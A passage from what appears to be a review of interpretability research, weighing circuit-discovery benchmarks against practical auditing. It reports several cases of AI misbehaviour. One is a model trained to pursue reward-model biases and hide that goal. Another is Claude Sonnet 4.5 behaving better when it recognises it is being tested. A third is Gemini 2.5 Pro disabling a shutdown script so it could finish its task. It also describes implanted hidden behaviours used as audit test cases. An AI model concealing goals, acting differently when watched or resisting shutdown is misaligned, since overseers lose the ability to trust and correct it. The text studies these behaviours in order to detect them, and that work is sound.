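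Other work also suggests that sycophancy is more than one behaviour. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) divided it into three modes and ablated 96 heads one at a time. 26 of the heads mattered at least 1.5 times as much for one mode as for the others, but no head was specific to either of the remaining two. Ablating the two heads that the researchers had expected to serve those modes had almost no effect.

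Pandey tested whether a model that agrees with a false claim still detects that it is false. In twelve models, Pandey ranked the attention heads by how differently they respond to users with right and wrong opinions, and separately by how differently they respond to true and false statements. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads were the same, far more than expected by chance. Setting the shared heads to zero in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, but accuracy at judging statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%.

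In Chen and colleagues' study, ablating heads made models less sycophantic. Both findings can be right if one set of heads carries the user's opinion and the other carries a signal that the opinion is wrong.

The connections overlapped as well. In Gemma-2-2B, the effects of 275 edges on sycophancy had a correlation of 0.993 with their effects on judging false statements. As further controls, Pandey compared the shared heads with random heads that write equally large outputs, and with the heads that matter for unrelated tasks such as sentiment. Ablation left Qwen3-8B's accuracy at judging statements unchanged at 50%, but this is weaker evidence because the model was already doing no better than guessing.

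Pandey also tested explicit lying, using prompts that tell the model to assert a falsehood. In seven models, 25% to 74% of the top heads for this task were also top heads for sycophancy. Pandey uses "lying" to mean an internal signal that separates true from false statements, not an intent to deceive. A model that deceived people for its own purposes would not be told to lie, so these results don't show whether the same heads would be involved. None of these studies covers models' awareness of being tested.

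### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs, published in 2025, drop the requirement for a template and a counterfactual prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues described the method in *Circuit Tracing*:

1. Train a replacement for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. It consists of millions of features, of which only a few are active at a time. Each reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to that layer and later ones. Researchers label a feature by looking at the text that activates it.
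2. Run the original model on one prompt. Fix the attention patterns at their values on that prompt, and add an error term for whatever the features fail to reproduce. The output now matches the original exactly.
3. Calculate how much each active feature directly contributes to the others and to the output. With the attention patterns fixed, these contributions simply add up.
4. Remove the weakest features and connections, and group related features by hand.

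Each node in the IOI circuit is a whole attention head, and researchers have to run further experiments to learn what it does. Attribution graphs instead use features at single token positions as nodes, and these already have labels such as "Texas". But each graph covers only one prompt, so researchers have to compare many graphs to learn whether a mechanism is general.

The graphs also can't explain why a head attends where it does, because the method takes attention patterns as given. This would be a serious gap on IOI, where the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend. A graph could show "Mary" reaching the output but not why the model outputs that name rather than "John".

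Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They report that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are mostly these successes, and they say that even these graphs show only a small part of the model's mechanisms. Few comparable figures exist for other methods, because papers on circuit discovery rarely report how many behaviours the researchers tried and abandoned.

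The error terms guarantee exact agreement with the original output, so this agreement is no evidence that a graph is right. Without these terms, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model led to the same next token as the original model only about half the time.

The researchers therefore validated their graphs by intervening on the original model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude appeared to compute "Texas" first and then "Austin". Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" ones changed the answer to "Sacramento". Such a test can confirm that a feature has the predicted effect, but known circuits would be useful for finding mechanisms missing from the graph, which the test can't reveal.

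### The hidden-objective audit

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built a test case for a whole goal instead of a circuit. They trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when this was bad for users. Reward models score a language model's answers during training. The training documents described dozens of fictional biases in these models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model not to reveal its goal.

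Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the goal was. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the goal. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to trick the model into revealing the goal, and looked at features from sparse autoencoders.

The teams that found the goal did not use circuit discovery. They used features, which are also the nodes of attribution graphs, but did not trace the connections between them. They could search for suspicious features across many prompts, whereas a method like ACDC would have needed a defined behaviour first. The audit also provides no known circuit, because the researchers knew what goal they had trained but not which components implemented it.

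Lindsey and colleagues later traced attribution graphs in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to have the same kind of goal. They found that features related to reward-model biases were active whenever the model was about to speak as the assistant, even on unrelated topics. The researchers already knew about the goal, so they tested whether the graphs could be used to explain it rather than discover it.

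### Whether circuits improve practical results

A circuit could be useful without being a complete explanation, for example by showing which parts of a model to edit. A fair test compares edits to the circuit with edits to other parts of the same size.

Seth and colleagues ran three such tests with CircuitKIT, mainly on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. In the first, they removed the 30% of heads and MLPs that each method ranked as least important:

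| Ranking method | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Taylor, a standard gradient-based pruning method | 102.7% |
| IBCircuit | 98.6% |
| EAP | 86.6% |
| EAP-IG | 57.1% |
| Random | 51.9% |

IBCircuit did well but didn't beat the standard method. EAP-IG, which had the best average scores in MIB, was only slightly better than random. Across ten ranking methods, those with higher faithfulness under patching tended to have lower accuracy after pruning (a rank correlation of −0.78). These results come from one model, one task and one random seed, so the negative correlation may not hold elsewhere, but they do show that faithfulness doesn't guarantee a useful ranking.

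The second test used circuits to decide which components to store at higher precision when compressing a model. This did not perform significantly worse than treating all components alike, but that is not evidence that using circuits helped.

In the third test, they fine-tuned only the 30% of components ranked as most important. Averaged over 16 combinations of model and method, accuracy was 0.1 percentage points lower than with a random 30%. Fine-tuning either set damaged general language ability less than fine-tuning the whole model, so the protection came from changing fewer weights rather than from how the components were chosen.

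CircuitKIT includes questions about hazardous knowledge among its tasks, but Seth and colleagues report no unlearning experiment. Another paper from the same company does. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, used EAP-IG to rank MLP layers by their importance for questions about dangerous biology, and then trained the model to get those questions wrong by changing only the ten top layers. They also enlarged small weight changes so that compressing the model afterwards would not undo them. These are results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before compression:

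| Part of the model changed | Accuracy on hazardous biology | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 60.3% |
| Top-ranked layers | 43.0% | 57.3% |
| Random selection of the same size | 50.0% | 47.0% |
| Lowest-ranked layers | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Whole model, using NPO, an existing method | 44.3% | 56.3% |

Choosing layers with EAP-IG worked better than choosing them at random, particularly for preserving general knowledge. But the random result comes from a single selection, and another selection might give a different result.

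The method's advantage over NPO is small. Sadhu and colleagues report that it lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and NPO by 32.0, although they also say that NPO achieved only half as much forgetting. After compression the gap was slightly larger, with accuracy at 39.0% for their method and 42.3% for NPO. On dangerous chemistry, NPO caused more forgetting, lowering accuracy to 25.3% compared with 33.3% for their method, but it also removed more general knowledge.

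The forgetting was also incomplete. On Qwen-3-8B, accuracy on hazardous biology fell only from 80.3% to 61.7%, while guessing would give 25%. A circuit made of ten whole MLP layers is much coarser than the edge-level circuits in earlier sections, so the experiment is weak evidence for the value of finding individual edges.

Yu and colleagues report the clearest benefit over a random choice. They restricted safety training to the neurons in their refusal circuits and compared this with training the same number of random neurons. Averaged over four training runs per model, the share of harmful requests that still succeeded was 5.5% with circuit neurons and 20.3% with random neurons for Llama, 11.3% and 19.8% for Qwen, and 5.4% and 12.6% for Mistral.

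Training the circuits did not clearly reduce side effects. In the main comparison using the same kind of training, models whose trained neurons were chosen at random kept about as much general ability, and in two of the three models they refused harmless requests less often. As in the CircuitKIT experiment, changing few weights seems to have been enough to limit side effects. But here the choice of weights did affect how well the model learned to refuse, even though another search would probably have chosen a largely different set.

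## Deciding how much weight toy benchmarks should carry

Anyone who develops or funds a discovery method has to decide how much a result on a toy task should count. Some researchers treat passing such tests as a minimum requirement, while others think the tests draw effort away from the behaviours that matter.

### Does failing an easy test rule a method out?

Gupta and colleagues accept that results on InterpBench may not carry over to larger models. But they argue that a method that can't find the right circuit even there will not give faithful results on state-of-the-art language models.

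The argument assumes that the small models are easier in every way that affects the method. EAP is one of the better methods in MIB but did badly on InterpBench, probably in large part because InterpBench's models have unusually small gradients. Gupta and colleagues also made an exception for sparse autoencoders, which they did not test on InterpBench because its models have so few features that the results would mean little. A sparse autoencoder that failed there could still work on a language model.

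Mueller and colleagues ran the same methods on a model with a known circuit and on four language models, which allows a rough check of the inference. The right-hand column averages their CMD scores over eleven combinations of model and task:

| Method | AUROC on the known circuit (higher is better) | Average CMD on language models (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending token embeddings | 0.71 | 0.07 |
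| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Attribution patching on nodes | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.72 |

Attribution patching on nodes did worse than random scores on the known circuit, but its circuits matched the language models much better than random circuits did. Information flow routes tied with EAP-IG on the known circuit but did little better than random on the language models, and worse than random on IOI in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1.

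Exact edge patching failed on the known circuit but did well on IOI in GPT-2 small. On IOI in Qwen-2.5 it did much worse than EAP-IG, with a CMD of 0.49 compared with 0.02. Rejecting it because it failed on the known circuit would have been a mistake for GPT-2 but reasonable for Qwen.

This is only one known circuit, and a good CMD doesn't prove that a method found the right mechanism. But the claim was about faithful results on language models, and CMD measures faithfulness, so the inference fails as a strict rule.

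Results on toy benchmarks can predict, though imperfectly, whether a method works on language models. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of new methods work on language models, and that a known-circuit test is passed by 90% of those and by 60% of the methods that don't work. A pass then raises the probability that a method works from 30% to 39%, and a failure lowers it to 10%. If oddities of the small models make more of the working methods fail, so that only 70% of them pass, a failure lowers the probability only to 24%.

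The tester should therefore diagnose a failure before rejecting the method. They can change the metric or the ablation, or retrain the small model so that its gradients are larger. If the method then succeeds, the original failure is only weak evidence against it. If it keeps failing on several models and nobody can explain why, that is a good reason not to trust it on a model whose circuit is unknown. A pass shows that the code works and that the method can recover at least one simple mechanism.

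Funders could also pay for better test models. Gupta and colleagues suggest training models that each contain many circuits, and controlling parts smaller than a whole attention head. If a circuit discovery method failed on such a model, it would be harder to blame the model.

### What a shared benchmark rewards

Mueller and colleagues describe a benchmark as a claim about what a field should consider important. With MIB, they claim that interpretability methods should locate the mechanism for a task and confirm it by intervention. They wanted MIB to replace comparisons on tasks and metrics that each researcher chose separately.

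*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, reports that the field still lacks widely accepted standards. Researchers compare sparse autoencoders on how well they reconstruct activations, and circuit discovery methods on faithfulness or speed, so improvements in different lines of work are hard to compare. The survey also leaves open whether there is an objectively right mechanistic explanation. If there isn't, no benchmark can show which method is best in general.

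Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that a shared benchmark can also lead researchers to tune their methods to a narrow set of cases. This is why MIB includes multiple-choice and science questions, which few interpretability researchers had studied. If a method developed on IOI also works on these, its earlier success is less likely to be a result of such tuning. But this check gets weaker with use, because entrants can now develop methods for MIB's tasks too. The private test set keeps them from fitting particular prompts, but they can still fit a type of question.

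Available benchmarks also influence which problems researchers choose. Moghadasi and Ghaderi say they chose IOI to study a model's failures because GPT-2 small gets some prompts right and some wrong, the answer is a single token, the template varies in controlled ways, and earlier findings are available for comparison. Adhikari likewise presents toy models as controlled settings for developing and validating tools. These are sound reasons for a single paper, but none of them is a need to understand how a model identifies an indirect object.

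The same tasks are now also used to judge research. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which evaluates interpretability research by running it, includes IOI, Greater-Than, docstrings and acronyms among its replication tasks. Evaluating a replication took 1.0 hours on average, compared with 3.35 hours for a repository written by human researchers. Familiar tasks take less time to check, which gives evaluators a reason to choose them again.

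Stephen Casper, a PhD student at MIT, criticised this pattern in a 2023 series of blog posts, which he discussed in an interview with Filan (2023). Casper objected that researchers rarely explained why they had chosen a task, so readers couldn't tell whether the researchers had tried several and reported the one that worked. He also objected that a person could easily guess the solutions to these tasks, whereas people use neural networks for problems they can't solve by writing a program. He thought toy problems still had a place but should not take up most of the field's effort. He had also helped build an alternative benchmark, which tests whether interpretability tools can find Trojans, hidden behaviours that researchers plant in a network.

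### Google DeepMind's change of direction

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering of networks as its main aim, a decision explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. According to *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, Arthur Conmy, the lead author of the ACDC paper, and János Kramár, a co-author of Tracr, co-wrote *A Pragmatic Vision*. Some of the people who built the toy tests therefore concluded that their own time was better spent on other work. The same review estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked in this pragmatic style in 2025.

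The team was disappointed by how little progress it and others had made towards full reverse-engineering. Sparse autoencoders still reproduced activations with significant errors, and self-repair, in which other components compensate for an ablated one, made interventions hard to interpret. Models had also started to show behaviours that safety researchers had only been able to speculate about, such as recognising when they are being tested. Most existing techniques struggled with these behaviours because they involve large models, long chains of reasoning and complex environments.

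The team now starts from a long-term safety goal and picks a proxy task, an objective test on a current model that should track progress towards that goal. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researchers that they had got closer to the goal. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, or training a probe (a simple classifier that reads activations). They are open to work on toy models or GPT-2 small, but they expect a stronger justification for it because the findings may be quirks of a small model.

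Their main example is Anthropic's 2025 testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for test awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The vector that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

In another example, the team didn't need access to the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read its reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

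The team's experience with sparse autoencoders is the closest parallel to circuit discovery. Nanda writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team spent the first half of 2024 improving reconstruction scores and learned little about whether sparse autoencoders were useful. It learned more by trying to use them. They were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but they did worse than steering vectors and probes when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to find. Similarly, an improvement in CMD from 0.08 to 0.05 is hard to interpret because nobody has shown how low CMD must be for a circuit to help an auditor.

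Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, reaches a similar judgement about safety but remains optimistic about the field. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing its training and system prompt. As far as the public knows, circuit analysis played no part. In the near term, Potts would assess a model's risks through adversarial testing of its behaviour, and invest in interpretability for when such tests start to fail.

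### Objections, and the team's answers

Google DeepMind itself points out that proxy tasks can mislead too. A lie detector that only detects when a model writes "I should lie now" would score perfectly on some benchmarks but miss real deception. The team recommends that researchers keep looking for ways their own proxy tasks fail, and replace any that no longer track the goal.

*AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 language models, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours that it does not disclose when asked. An AI agent that investigated them had much more success with models trained on synthetic documents than with models trained on demonstrations, so a tool's score depends partly on the training method used to implant the behaviour.

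Some of the models may also not behave as described. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of them before using them as test cases. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to show the behaviour more often than an ordinary Qwen3-14B, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. Only seven passed, so an auditing tool that found nothing in the other six might have been right.

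*Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a tool that helps auditors find implanted behaviours would help as much with behaviours that arise naturally. Tests on known circuits have the same limitation, because a method that recovers those circuits may not work as well on circuits that arise naturally.

**A method can improve a score without improving anyone's understanding of the model.** Yogesh argues in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that pragmatic interpretability puts its researchers at a disadvantage, because they do the extra work of looking inside the model but then compete with simpler methods that don't. If only measurable improvements count, a line of research that helps people understand models but doesn't beat a baseline will end.

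The Sonnet 4.5 result shows why the distinction matters. The rise from 0% to 8% could mean that the model misbehaves when it thinks nobody is testing it, or that the steering vector itself contained something related to misbehaviour. The team considers the second explanation unlikely, but the score alone can't rule it out.

The team replies that a proxy task can itself test understanding. For example, a researcher who believes that one direction in the activations controls refusal can predict that removing it will make the model comply with harmful requests, and then check. This answers much of the objection in principle, but in practice the reply depends on whether research groups reward a confirmed prediction when a simple prompt would have solved the same problem.

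**Nobody can predict which basic research will matter.** Potts points out that number theory seemed irrelevant until modern encryption, and that many people once dismissed neural networks as a dead end. These examples show that dismissing a field is risky, but we can't use them to estimate how often obscure research proves useful, because people forget the fields that never did.

The team agrees that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, though its members disagree about how much of it to do. They want some of the field to continue with it, but they think too many researchers already choose it because they enjoy it, so the next researcher should probably do something more practical. For exploratory projects, they recommend stopping after a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, to look for a task that would confirm the findings.

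*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by one of the OpenAI researchers behind the weight-sparse transformers, defends the goal of fully understanding models. It compares the pragmatic approach to finding a bug by printing out a few values at a time, and mechanistic understanding to using a proper debugger. Someone who knows why a safety technique works is more likely to know when it will stop working. On this view, small models are useful because researchers who fully understood GPT-1 would have a better idea of how to approach GPT-2.

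The post also argues that the field can measure its progress, because its tests are far from exhausted. Every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation that the post's author can think of, so researchers have to use weaker tests. This is a reason to keep studying small models and not to be impressed by a high score on today's benchmarks.

A commenter on the post doubts that full understanding is possible, since no person could keep all the detail of a large model in mind. If the goal is only to answer particular questions more reliably, the commenter sees little difference between that and the pragmatic approach. In that case, the disagreement is mostly about how to divide people and money between the two approaches, and both sides accept that each should get some.

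### Which tests to require before an audit

Suppose a company wants to use a new discovery method to look for hidden behaviour in a model before releasing it. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* argues for judging interpretability research partly by what its explanations enable people to do. For an audit, that means helping investigators find problems they would otherwise miss. These four tests would give the company evidence of that:

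1. **Known circuits.** Run the method on several models from InterpBench with settings fixed in advance, and on a model with shuffled weights, where it should find nothing. Investigate every failure.
2. **Unfamiliar tasks.** Keep the same settings and use tasks that played no part in developing the method, on a model from the same family as the one to be audited. Check that the circuits are faithful under more than one type of ablation and stable when the prompts change.
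3. **Blind audits.** Give investigators a mixture of ordinary models and models with implanted behaviours, after confirming that the behaviours really appear. Compare investigators who have the method with others who have the same amount of time but only prompting, probes and steering.
4. **Predictions about the target model.** Use the method to explain a behaviour that arose naturally, write down what a particular intervention should change, and then carry it out.

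The blind audit should count most because it is closest to the intended use. It is also a demanding test. In *AuditBench*, tools that inspect the model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only prompt the model. A discovery method that adds nothing to what those tools find is not worth using in an audit, however well it recovers known circuits.

Recovering the published circuits for IOI or Greater-Than is a quick way to find bugs in new code, but it is not on the list because those circuits have gaps and a developer has probably seen the circuits while tuning the method.

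How strictly the company should apply the known-circuit test depends on what it will do with the method's output. If the method only suggests where to look, investigators can check each suggestion with an intervention, and they lose some time when a suggestion is wrong. The company could then use a method that did poorly on known circuits, as long as it helped in the blind audits.

If the company wants to conclude that a model contains no hidden mechanism, the method must rarely miss one. Testers then need known circuits, because they can count the parts a method missed only when they know the full circuit. The blind audits must also be much larger. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* reports that its own method, which isn't a form of circuit discovery, worked on all seven models that passed the screening. A method that succeeds seven times out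 of seven could still miss up to 35% of such cases (the upper 95% confidence limit).

Success on all 56 *AuditBench* models would lower that limit to about 5%, or to 19% if all the models with the same behaviour count as a single case. Both figures assume that the behaviour in the audited model resembles the implanted ones, which is the assumption an auditor has the least evidence for.
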